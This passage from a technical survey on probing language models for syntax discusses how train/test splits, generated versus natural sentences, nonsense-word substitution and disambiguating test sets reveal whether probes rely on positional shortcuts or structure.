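| Neighbouring words only | 46% |
| One or two places | 62% |
| All distances | 85% |

The last row is the control, a probe that has trained on long links. Its 85% is the figure to compare with the restricted probe's 46%, since both come from the same test set. Dependency probes can exceed 90% on an ordinary test set, but using that as the baseline would overstate the effect of the restricted training, because long links are harder for any probe, even one trained on them.

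The control matters even more for some other measures of difficulty. When Kunz and Kuhlmann ranked words by how badly earlier probes had done on them, part-of-speech accuracy on the hard set was very low, but it was generally almost as low for the control, so the test set itself was difficult. When they ranked examples by how quickly probes had learned them, the control did about as well as on ordinary test data, but accuracy fell sharply when the training set contained only the quickly learned examples. They found this hard to interpret because it isn't clear which patterns were missing from training.

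Splits by sentence length had much less effect. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained on sentences of under 17 words and tested on sentences of more than 29. For parts of speech, the probe was mostly one or two points below the control and never more than three. For dependency labelling, the gap was larger but still the smallest of any measure they tried. Long sentences also contain many short, easy links. A length split could be a harder test in a generated corpus, where length may determine the position of every word.

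They learned more about the layers by splitting the words into easy ones, which had their most frequent part-of-speech tag, and hard ones, which had a different tag. Accuracy on the hard words was very low in BERT's first layers and much higher in later ones, which suggests that early-layer probes relied heavily on the word itself. Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same pattern for nouns in unusual grammatical roles.

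The drop with distance is good evidence that the probe's rule for neighbouring words doesn't carry over to distant ones, but weaker evidence about what BERT represents. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that the probe may have used some other feature that also fitted the easy examples, so BERT could still represent the relevant knowledge. They argue, though, that false positives are currently the greater danger in probing.

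The mix of relations also changes with distance. A determiner is usually next to its noun, while a verb and its subordinate clause are often far apart. A probe trained only on neighbouring words will have seen few examples of some labels in the test set. The smaller training set matters little, because randomly halving the data lowered accuracy by at most one point. A generator can keep the relations constant by adding adverbs between the same subject and verb, so that the training and test sets differ only in distance.

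### The debate over random splits

Researchers also disagree about random splits of natural text. In 2019 Gorman and Bedrick showed that systems could rank differently on random splits than on one fixed, standard split, and argued for using random splits. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied that both kinds of split give overly optimistic scores.

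They compared several splits on seven language tasks, including two probing tasks with BERT. One split put the longest 10% or so of sentences in the test set. Another, the adversarial split, chose a test set that was as different as possible from the training data. The researchers also tested each system on new samples of similar text, such as other books. The scores below give the share of a random baseline's errors that the system avoided:

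| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a word in the sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detect two swapped neighbouring words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Label parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |

The random split overestimated performance on new text for all three tasks. For swapped words, which depend directly on word order, even the adversarial split gave scores that were much too high. For identifying words, both of the harder splits gave scores that were slightly too low. Over the seven tasks, the adversarial split came closest to the scores on new samples, and Søgaard and colleagues recommend it when independent test sets aren't available.

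Their aim was to predict performance on new text, whereas a probing study tests what a representation contains. A random split accurately predicts how a probe will do on more sentences from the same grammar, but this is rarely what the researcher wants to know. Drawing another 10,000 sentences from that grammar wouldn't provide a new sample in their sense, which would require a different grammar or natural text. Gorman and Bedrick's worry about relying on a single split still applies to grouped splits, and researchers can address it by repeating the split with different groups held out.

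*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, November 2026) introduces a software library with 31 ways to split a dataset into training and test sets. Some keep groups or near-duplicates together, some make the two sets as different as possible, and others deliberately put similar examples in both to check for leakage. Larson and Shah tested the library with linear classifiers on sentence vectors from a frozen model, which is essentially a probing set-up. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, accuracy was 87.2% with a random split and up to 36.1 points lower with adversarial splits.

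A test set can differ greatly from the training set without being harder. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, one method produced two sets whose sentences averaged 7.2 and 15.3 words. A classifier could tell the sets apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but accuracy at judging whether a review was positive did not fall. Larson and Shah therefore recommend measuring both how different the sets are and how much accuracy changes.

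They also warn that with 31 methods to choose from, it is easy to find one that makes a model look bad or good, so they advise researchers to always report the random split as well. Most of the methods measure similarity with an encoder's vectors, so the result depends on the encoder. For generated sentences, the saved trees are more reliable, and the library's grouped split can use them directly.

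### Holding out whole phenomena

The broadest split trains a probe on one grammatical phenomenon and tests it on another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (July 2026) used this split with BLiMP, a benchmark of generated English sentences in grammatical and ungrammatical versions. For each of 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the study trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40.

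The probe was the average representation of the grammatical sentences minus the average representation of the ungrammatical ones. A sentence was classified as grammatical if its representation pointed in that direction. A combination counted as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled training labels, by at least five percentage points.

With representations of the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranged from 7.8% for the smallest model to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations within the same phenomenon lowered this share by only 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.1 points for representations of the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. A probe trained on agreement errors could therefore often detect quite different errors, and a positional cue specific to agreement sentences can't explain that.

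The probes' accuracy is less impressive than their success rate. Probes were more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 6.6 points at the final punctuation mark and 14.0 points at the word where the error appeared. A probe also needed only a modest lead over shuffled labels to count as successful. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

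Some of the transfer came from similarities between the datasets, since probes did better on datasets with similar sentence lengths and more words in common with the training data. When the researchers estimated accuracy without these effects and without the effect of similar representations, it remained well above the level for shuffled labels. They also probed the word just before the error, where the two versions do not yet differ in grammaticality, and found no signal, so the probes were probably not using differences earlier in the sentence. The similarity measures did not include the error's position in the sentence, so a positional cue common to many of the datasets could still account for some of the transfer.

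## Training on one source of sentences and testing on another

Training and test sentences from the same grammar share its regularities, however strict the split. Researchers can avoid this by taking the two sets from different sources. A probe trained on newspaper text cannot learn a cue that exists only in a generator's output. But a low score is then harder to explain, because the sources also differ in vocabulary, length and constructions.

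### Dutch subjects and verbs

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds wanted to know whether two Dutch models, BERTje (based on BERT) and RobBERT (based on RoBERTa), represent which noun is the subject of which verb when a sentence has several of each. A probe trained on sentences generated by their own grammars might rely on relative position, so they trained theirs on natural sentences and tested it on generated ones.

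One of their two constructions, verb raising, shows why they were worried. Dutch lists the nouns first and collects the verbs at the end:

| Dutch | iemand ziet | de student | de hond | de oefeningen | leren | eten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | somebody sees | the student | the dog | the exercises | teach | eat |

The sentence means that somebody sees the student teach the dog to eat the exercises. After the opening "iemand ziet", the first noun is the subject of the first verb, the second noun is the subject of the second verb, and so on at any depth. A probe could get all of these sentences right by counting nouns and verbs.

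The other construction uses control verbs, which determine who carries out a later action. "De student belooft de docent te studeren" means "the student promises the teacher to study", so the subject of the main clause will do the studying. If "vraagt" ("asks") replaces "belooft", the object will do it. The nouns are in the same places in both sentences, so position alone cannot give the right answer for both.

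An ordinary context-free grammar is poorly suited to verb raising because the lines linking subjects to their verbs cross. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds used a multiple context-free grammar, in which one symbol can stand for two separate strings. For example, if a symbol holds the pair "de hond de oefeningen" and "eten", a rule can add "de student" to the front of the first string and "leren" to the front of the second. The last rule joins the two strings and puts "iemand ziet" in front. The grammar records each verb's subject as it builds the sentence.

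With a limit on nesting, there were 307 trees for control verbs and 30 for verb raising. Each tree was filled with ten different choices of words.

The training sentences came from Lassy-Small, a hand-annotated corpus of written Dutch. About 12,000 of its 65,000 samples had at least two different subjects and no more than 30 words. The researchers trained on 10,000 of these and used the other 2,000 to choose the best version of each probe. The probe combines the token vectors of each noun phrase and each verb into single vectors, compares every verb with every noun phrase in the sentence, and picks the best match. The researchers averaged the results over three probes per model.

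| Test sentences | BERTje | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Dutch | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Generated, control verbs | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Generated, verb raising | 43.1% | 29.2% |

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds conclude that neither model has learned to identify subjects in these nested constructions. The scores don't fully support this, because two things changed between training and test:

| BERTje | Mostly ordinary constructions | Nested constructions |
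|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 97.6% | not measured |
| Generated sentences | not measured | 48.0% and 43.1% |

Either of the missing scores would help show how much of the drop comes from the constructions and how much from the generated text. The researchers suggest checking whether the probes' errors on natural sentences occur in the same constructions.

### Which verbs the probes got wrong

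Accuracy fell as sentences gained nouns, but so did the accuracy expected from guessing. On control verbs, BERTje's accuracy fell from 81.1% with two nouns to 42.9% with five, while chance fell from 50% to 20%. RobBERT's accuracy on verb raising fell from 46.3% to 11.4%, both below chance.

A probe that scores below chance is usually following a rule that gives wrong answers. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds found that RobBERT's probe tended to treat the noun phrase directly before an infinitive as its subject. In the generated sentences this amounts to picking the last noun, so we can work out how the rule would score for each type of verb:

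| Verb | "Pick the last noun" | RobBERT | BERTje |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verb without an object, such as "sleep" | 100% | 89.1% | 53.4% |
| Final verb with an object, such as "eat" | 0% | 24.3% | 53.8% |
| Earlier verb in the cluster, such as "teach" | 0% | 12.9% | 36.7% |

RobBERT's scores, unlike BERTje's, are close to what the positional rule predicts. RobBERT's probe appears to have learned this rule from natural text, where it often works. In "dat de hond slaapt" ("that the dog sleeps"), for example, the subject stands directly before the verb. Training on natural sentences kept the probe from learning the generator's counting rule but not from learning the positional one.

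The breakdown for control verbs is harder to interpret:

| Verb or verbs introduced by the rule | BERTje | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 100% | 93.6% |
| Main verb and a causative such as "let" | 67.0% | 58.1% |
| Infinitive without an object | 43.1% | 41.2% |
| Infinitive with an object | 34.6% | 19.6% |
| Nested control verb | 36.1% | 21.0% |
| Nested control verb and a causative | 27.1% | 17.0% |

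The probes nearly always found the subject of the main verb, even when the sentence began with an adverb and the subject came after the verb. But the main subject is the first noun in either order, so a probe that always picked the first noun would score 100%.

The other verbs are evidence against a purely positional rule. In the simplest sentences, a probe that always chose the noun nearest to the infinitive would be right after "ask" and wrong after "promise". BERTje's probe had similarly low accuracy on both types of control verb, at 36.1% for verbs like "ask" and 34.4% for verbs like "promise". RobBERT's probe scored 37.8% and 18.7%, so it leaned towards the object.

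The researchers also measured consistency on the control sentences. They grouped predictions for the same verb slot in the same tree, where only the words varied, and calculated how often the probe gave its most common answer. A probe that relied only on the order of the nouns would score 100%. The BERTje probe scored 68.4% and the RobBERT probe 63%, so the choice of words often changed the answer. These scores should be compared with chance, because random guessing also produces a most common answer. Over ten sentences, guessing would give a consistency of about 62% with two nouns and 38% with five.

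The probes on control verbs therefore cannot have relied on noun order alone, although they may have used it together with the words. There is no consistency score for verb raising, where RobBERT's errors look most positional.

### The one-shot test

As a check on their data, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds generated one new sentence from each tree, with different words, and trained the models and probes together on these sentences for a few epochs. They then tested both on the original generated sentences.

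| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERTje, control verbs | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| BERTje, verb raising | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| RobBERT, control verbs | 40.6% | 61.6% |
| RobBERT, verb raising | 29.2% | 36.7% |

They infer that the training generalized beyond the particular words and that their generator is internally consistent. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the test provides little evidence about whether the models represented the structure before this training. For every test sentence, the training set contained another sentence generated from the same tree. In verb raising, where the words never affect the answer, memorising one answer per tree would be enough for a perfect score. The training also changed the models' weights, so the new scores don't measure the original representations.

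This kind of test has a more general form, which Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed for working out why a model fails on a challenge dataset. They continue training the model on a small number of challenge examples and then test it on both the original data and the challenge data:

| Original data | Challenge data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high | Score rises to match | The original training data lacked variety |
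| No change | No change | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix |
| Score falls | Score may rise | The two datasets reward different rules |

They applied it to systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence lowered these systems' accuracy, but training on 100 examples restored over 90% of the accuracy one system had lost. Further training hardly helped with misspelled words.

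A quick recovery can itself come from a positional shortcut. In one reading-comprehension dataset, every passage ends with an added sentence designed to distract the system. After training on 400 examples, a system recovered more than 60% of its lost performance on this dataset but got worse on ordinary passages. Liu and colleagues think it probably relied on the distracting sentence always coming last. *Curriculum* (2022), which presents a benchmark of linguistic phenomena, similarly notes that a model can do well after this kind of training by adopting superficial cues.

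The Dutch study reports no scores on natural sentences after the extra training, so its results can't distinguish a lack of variety from a conflict between the two sources. For probing, a better design would be to freeze the language model, train only the probe on sentences from some of the trees, and then test the probe on the remaining trees and on natural text.

### Positional bias in natural text

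Natural training sentences have their own regularities, and the strongest is that most linked words are close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how this affects structural probes and the related polar probe, which also learns the type and direction of each link. They trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and tested them on generated sentences with three kinds of nesting:

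| Structure | Example with two levels of nesting | What further nesting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | the mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance from the main subject to its verb, and number of competing nouns |
| Centre embedding | the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Distance for the outer pairs, and depth of the innermost pair |
| Right branching | the cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, while every subject stays next to its verb |

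Each structure had its own grammar but drew on a shared vocabulary, and only determiners could repeat within a sentence.

In simple sentences with only adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. In centre-embedded sentences, the probes did better on the inner subject-verb pairs than on the outer ones. The inner pairs are deeper in the tree but closer together, so distance mattered more than depth. Depth also had an effect, since accuracy declined with depth in right-branching sentences, where the distance is constant.

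On the sentences with one prepositional phrase described earlier, where wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones, BERT-large did somewhat better, perhaps because it can use the words on both sides of a given word.

The same problem appears in other models and in newspaper text. The regression that Vigneaux and colleagues fitted to BERT-base implies that doubling the typical distance between linked words lowers accuracy by about 17 percentage points, if the spread of distances and the variety of words stay the same. Probes did best on links in set expressions and links involving small groups of function words, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary. They did worst on links between two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

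Vigneaux and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled. Some of the links that had been easiest to recover were harder to recover from this model, which they take to suggest that models may learn the more formulaic links by detecting short word sequences. If so, high scores on these links could carry over to generated sentences that contain the same sequences, but they would show little about structure.

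Structural probes detect some differences that distance doesn't explain. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used constructed sentences in which an embedded subject and its verb were always the same number of steps apart in the dependency tree. The two words were also adjacent in both a baseline condition and finite clauses, so neither tree distance nor word distance predicts a difference between those two conditions. The probe still placed the words closer together in finite clauses. In a further test that kept the main verb the same, the ordering of the conditions held in all 13 models.

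Researchers who want to avoid positional bias therefore face a trade-off. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds trained on natural text to avoid the regularities of a grammar, while Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training on controlled sentences to improve probes on long and deeply nested links. Mixing the two could help if the generated sentences vary in link length and the test set contains different trees. Researchers could also select natural sentences so that short and long links are equally common, though long links with the right labels may be scarce.

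### Replacing the words with nonsense

A test set can also come from the same source as the training set but use different words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used this method to test whether syntactic probes rely on meaning. They took test sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings, keeping the tree and word order the same. They used 1,361 invented words, or 2,377 forms counting different endings and parts of speech.

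The structural probe and the perceptron probe were both trained on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe learns distances that directly give the right tree. On nonsense sentences, the share of links it recovered was 15.4 percentage points lower, averaged over the three models. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined word vectors with position vectors.

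The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between true and predicted tree distances. Its advantage over the baseline that stores one tree per sentence length became much smaller:

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on nonsense sentences, slightly below the 0.584 for a baseline that simply links neighbouring words.

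These baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on both sets, as would a probe that used only position. The drop in the probes' accuracy therefore shows that they relied partly on the words. It doesn't show whether the rest of their accuracy came from structure or position, so testing on nonsense sentences does not replace a test that changes the word order.

A probe's lead over a word-blind baseline is more informative than its raw score, because simple baselines can do well when there are few possible trees. Five words can form only 125 trees if links have no direction or label, and some of these trees are much more common than others. The drop could come from the probes, which had learned to use meaning because it was available in training, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the language models lack syntax. They recommend training probes on nonsense sentences as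 well, but didn't have enough invented words to do so.

Another possible cause is that the words were unfamiliar. Invented words do not appear in a model's training data, and the tokenizer often splits them into several tokens, so the model may represent them less well for reasons unrelated to syntax. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) reduces this problem by replacing each content word with another real word that occurs in the same syntactic context, with rules to keep the sentence grammatical. It covers Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

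Real words can also lower the scores. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms while trying to keep the syntax the same. One change turned "Can't anyone help you?" into "Can't anyone service you?". Probes on BERT and RoBERTa lost accuracy, in some cases dropping to about chance. The researchers tried several replacements for each sentence and kept the most damaging one, so an ordinary replacement would lower accuracy less.

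Unusual word combinations may matter less than these results suggest. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy barely depended on how predictable the linked words were for the model. Some evidence also suggests that models remain sensitive to structure in nonsense text. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' behavior on hierarchical and linear grammars. The advantage for hierarchical grammars shrank on nonsense sentences but persisted in every model tested.

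### Training on synthetic errors

Researchers can also train on artificial data and test on established benchmarks. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* for a probe that distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books rather than generating them from templates. They then added synthetic errors to a copy of each sentence, where possible, by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words.

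A linear probe used the representation of the last token, usually a punctuation mark. The researchers chose its layer and settings using only the synthetic data, then tested it on three English benchmarks. For comparison, they scored each sentence by its average log-probability per token under the language model.

On BLiMP, the probe gave the grammatical sentence a higher score in 80% to 88% of pairs across six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The grammatical sentence had the higher string probability in 75% to 80% of pairs. The gap between the two methods was larger on benchmarks where sentences are scored individually. On CoLA, AUROC was about 0.75 to 0.82 for the probe and 0.64 to 0.69 for string probability. On SyntaxGym, AUROC was about 0.58 to 0.69 for the probe and little better than chance for string probability.

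A positional cue learned in training would be of limited use on BLiMP. Inserting or deleting words changes a sentence's length, so a probe might learn something from length. But in a BLiMP pair like "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", both sentences have four words and differ only in the last. Knowing which template produced a pair doesn't help either, because every template produces sentences with both labels.

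The probes' accuracy varied widely between phenomena. They were right for 90% to 99% of pairs that tested agreement between a determiner and its noun. For ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can infer, they were right for only 71% to 78%, compared with 82% to 89% for string probability. Training on random insertions and deletions may not teach the probe much about this kind of error.

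Wang and colleagues also trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on the synthetic errors. These probes distinguished the original sentences from the damaged ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, so transfer was much better in this direction than in the reverse. A missing or misplaced word is often easy to detect, which makes this direction a weak test. Researchers who use two sources should report both directions and pay more attention to the harder one.

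The English probes worked to some extent in other languages, so they are less likely to rely on a cue tied to English word positions. On Swedish sentences, the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for string probability. But on Dutch pairs, they were less accurate than string probability in all four models tested.

### Finding the cause of a drop

When a probe does well on one source and badly on another, there are at least four possible explanations. Each predicts a different result if the researcher changes one thing at a time:

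| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe uses a positional rule | Apply the rule to the test sentences, then change the distance or order while keeping the words | The probe makes the same errors as the rule |
| The sentences are unfamiliar | Test simple sentences from the same generator, and natural sentences with the difficult construction | Simple generated sentences also score badly, while difficult natural ones do not |
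| The probe is weak or poorly trained | Keep the representations fixed and change the probe or its training data | Accuracy rises on new trees |
| The model doesn't encode the structure | Train several kinds of probe on balanced examples of the construction | All of them fail on new trees |

Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several explanations for their own results, including training data dominated by neighbouring words, representations that a linear probe cannot read accurately, and models that don't fully encode the syntax. More than one of these can be true. In their experiments, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly with distance than the structural probe did, although both used representations from the same layers, so at least part of the structural probe's drop must come from the probe itself.

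Testing whether natural training data caused a probe's low score on generated sentences requires the right comparison, as in Kunz and Kuhlmann's distance-based split. Here, a second probe is trained on generated sentences and tested on trees that were not in its training set. If it also scores low, the natural training data cannot be the only problem. A high score is evidence against the natural training data only if the position-only baselines fail on the same test, because otherwise the second probe may have learned another positional rule from the generated sentences.

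For RobBERT on verb raising, the errors suggest a positional rule. To confirm this, the researcher could add an object after the subject of the final verb, for example by changing "sleep" to "eat the exercises", and check whether the probe picks the object instead. For BERTje on control verbs, the low consistency makes a purely positional explanation unlikely, but unfamiliar sentences, a weak probe or missing structure could still explain it. A useful next step would be to freeze BERTje and train a new probe on half of the 307 trees.

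Missing structure is the hardest explanation to establish, because another probe might find structure that the tested ones missed. The model's behavior doesn't settle the matter either. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) applied three types of syntax probe to BLiMP sentences and compared the results with the models' ability to choose the grammatical sentence. None of the probes significantly predicted performance across the benchmark. Among individual phenomena, two of the probes correlated significantly with performance, but only on anaphor agreement, the match between a word like "themselves" and the noun it refers to.

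## Testing on sentences where the positional and structural rules disagree

The RobBERT probe's errors on Dutch verb raising suggested that it followed a positional rule. Researchers can also design an experiment from the start to show which rule a probe follows. They train the probe on an ambiguous set, where a positional and a structural rule give the same labels, and test it on a disambiguating set, where the two rules give different labels. The training data favours neither rule, so the probe's answers on the test set show which one it adopted.

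Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, write $s(x)=1$ if the structural rule gives the right answer for sentence $x$, and $p(x)=1$ if the positional rule does:

| Sentences | $s(x)$ | $p(x)$ | Score of a purely positional probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Ordinary test set | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Disambiguating test set | 1 | 0 | 0% |

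The ordinary test set shows whether the probe has learned the task at all. On the disambiguating set, a score near 0% is as clear a result as one near 100%.

### Question formation

The design comes from work on networks that learn a task from scratch. Building on a 2007 experiment by Frank and Mathis, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, generated 120,000 sentences and trained networks either to repeat a sentence or to turn it into a question. For sentences with a relative clause on the subject, such as "my walrus that will eat can giggle", the training set included only the repetition task. These are the only sentences for which "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary" produce different questions.

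Networks rarely produced the whole question correctly, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which shows the auxiliary the network moved. They trained 1,200 networks, using 100 random starting points for each combination of six architectures and two versions of the grammar. Only one architecture, a gated recurrent network with attention, showed a strong preference for the main auxiliary. The starting point also mattered. In another architecture, most networks moved the first auxiliary, but one moved the main auxiliary almost every time.

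Scoring only the first word hid some odd behaviour. In 24% of its outputs, the best architecture put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim?". First-word accuracy counts these outputs as structural, although no structural rule would delete the auxiliary inside the relative clause. Only 3% of the outputs moved and deleted the correct auxiliary.

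In their 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues added a second task, which was to put past-tense sentences into the present. One architecture that had usually moved the main auxiliary in questions, with a median accuracy of 78%, scored 0% here because it made verbs agree with the nearest noun. Good results on one pair of rules may therefore depend on details of the task. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses both tasks and adds others, including the passive:

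| Task | Structural rule | Linear rule | A sentence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a question | Move the main auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary | my walrus that will eat can giggle |
| Change the tense | Agree with the subject | Agree with the most recent noun | my zebra by the yaks swam |
| Form a passive | Move the object to the front | Move the second noun phrase to the front | the dog near the trees chased the cat |

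Each of its tasks has 100,000 training examples and 10,000 disambiguating ones.

### The main auxiliary

Lin and colleagues applied the design to probes on a frozen model, generating all their sentences from a grammar:

| Set | Sentences | Example | First auxiliary | Main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40,000 | the cat will sleep | will | will |
| Development | 10,000 | the cat will eat the fish that can swim | will | will |
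| Test | 10,000 | the cat that can meow will sleep | can | will |

The near-perfect scores at every layer, mentioned earlier, came from the development set. On the test set, accuracy was above 85% for both BERT versions in all layers after the fifth, and the smaller BERT was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. Always picking the first auxiliary would score 0%, and guessing between two auxiliaries would score 50%. Almost all the wrong answers were the first auxiliary.

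These scores rule out "pick the first auxiliary" as the main explanation for the middle layers, but the probe could still be using another shortcut. The training sentences include relative clauses on the object, where the auxiliary is labeled "not main". In "the fish that can swim", this auxiliary comes right after "that". A probe could learn that an auxiliary right after "that" or "who" is never the main one, which also gives the right answer for "the cat that can meow will sleep".

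This shortcut fails on "the cat that the dog can love will sleep", where "can" follows a noun. The grammar has three patterns for relative clauses, and only this one separates the auxiliary from "that". If the patterns were equally common, a probe using the shortcut would guess on a third of the test sentences and score roughly 83%. The near-perfect scores on the smaller BERT are well above this, but a score of 85% is not. Reporting accuracy separately for each pattern would show how much the shortcut contributes.

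The improvement around layer 4 could mean that BERT doesn't represent the main clause until then, or that the information is there earlier but is harder for the probe to use than position. The second explanation is plausible because exact position also becomes much harder to recover at layer 4. Training another set of probes on sentences that contradict "pick the first auxiliary" would help distinguish between these explanations.

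### The subject noun

In the second experiment, the training sentences were like "the bee can sting the boy", where the subject is always the first noun. The test sentences had either compound nouns ("the queen bee can sting") or possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"). In both, the subject is "bee" but the first noun is "queen".

| Model | Compound nouns | Possessives |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Nearly perfect in later layers | Poor |
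| BERT-large | Below 50% | Poor |

When BERT-large's probes were wrong on compounds, they consistently picked the object, such as "boy" in "the queen bee can sting the boy". Neither the positional nor the structural rule predicts this, and the object was never the right answer in training. Lin and colleagues could not explain the result. Accuracy alone would suggest that the probes were picking the first noun, so researchers need to check which word a probe picked as well as how often it was wrong.

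For possessives, Lin and colleagues suggest that the token "'s" is the cause, because it can also be short for "is", as in "she's sleeping". If BERT treats it as a verb, "queen" looks like the subject. They infer that BERT may rely on local cues instead of representing the structure of the whole sentence in a unified way. Their grammar made possessives only from singular nouns, so a simple check would be to test plurals such as "the queens' bee", which have no "'s".

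A local cue could also explain part of BERT-base's success on compounds. In "the queen bee can sting", "bee" comes right before the auxiliary, as it does in "the bee can sting". A probe that favoured nouns in this position would do well on compounds, and it would fail on possessives if BERT represented "'s" as an auxiliary. The probe can't have used only this cue, though, because the grammar also produces subjects like "the bee near the dog", where the wrong noun comes before the auxiliary.

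### Twenty pairs of rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a larger set of tests, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa instead of probing a frozen model, so their results show which rule a model comes to use, not what its original representations contain.

Each of the 20 tasks asks a yes-or-no question about a sentence and pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features:

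| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence begins with "the" (absolute position) |
| There is an irregular past-tense verb | "The" comes before "a" (relative position) |
| There is an adjective | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |
| The sentence has a control verb or adjective, as in "Sue is eager to sleep" | The sentence contains "the" |
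| | The sentence is in title case |

The sentences come in groups of eight, in a 2 × 2 × 2 design that varies whether the linguistic feature is present, whether the surface feature is present, and which of two sets of templates the sentence comes from. The simplified examples below pair the "-ing" feature with relative position. The main verb in each ends in "-ing", so the answer under the linguistic rule is "yes".

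| Use | Templates | Do the rules agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First set | Yes | the cat who eats a mouse is purring |
| Added to training in small amounts | First set | No | a cat who eats the mouse is purring |
| Main test | Second set | No | a rumour that the student left is spreading |
| Extra test | Second set | Yes | the rumour that a student left is spreading |

With new templates in the main test, a model can't succeed by recognising a template, but it might fail simply because the sentences are unfamiliar. The extra test checks for this with equally unfamiliar sentences on which both rules give the right answer. Lin and colleagues' main-auxiliary test could have a similar check, using sentences such as "the cat that meows will sleep". The subject has a relative clause, but there is only one auxiliary, so both rules give "will".

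The result for each task is the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic labels on the main test:

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the incorrect ones. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among both the labels and the answers, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5.

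Warstadt and colleagues tested 12 versions of RoBERTa that they had trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They first fine-tuned each model on each feature without a competing rule, and excluded results where the model had failed to learn one of the two features. When the fine-tuning data fit both rules, only the public version consistently showed some preference for linguistic rules, but it still often followed the surface rule.

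They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with examples that contradicted the surface rule. With 10,000 training examples, 0.1% is ten sentences.

| Words in pretraining | Contradicting examples needed before linguistic rules began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% for a complete switch |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
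| About 30 billion | Few or none |

The models easily learned both position features when no other rule competed with them. In the ambiguous tasks, they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. They also preferred word order and the presence of "the", though less strongly, while sentence length had little influence. Warstadt and colleagues plot the scores for the position tasks instead of listing them, so the comparison is only qualitative. Both position features concern the word "the", so the results may not carry over to a rule such as "pick the first noun".

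### Adding a few contradicting examples to a probe's training

The same procedure works with a frozen model. Suppose again that a representation has a positional feature of size $a$ and a structural feature of size $c$, and that the probe gives them the weights $w_p$ and $w_s$. Where the two rules agree, the probe is right if

$$a\,w_p + c\,w_s > 0.$$

Where they disagree, it is right only if

$$c\,w_s > a\,w_p.$$

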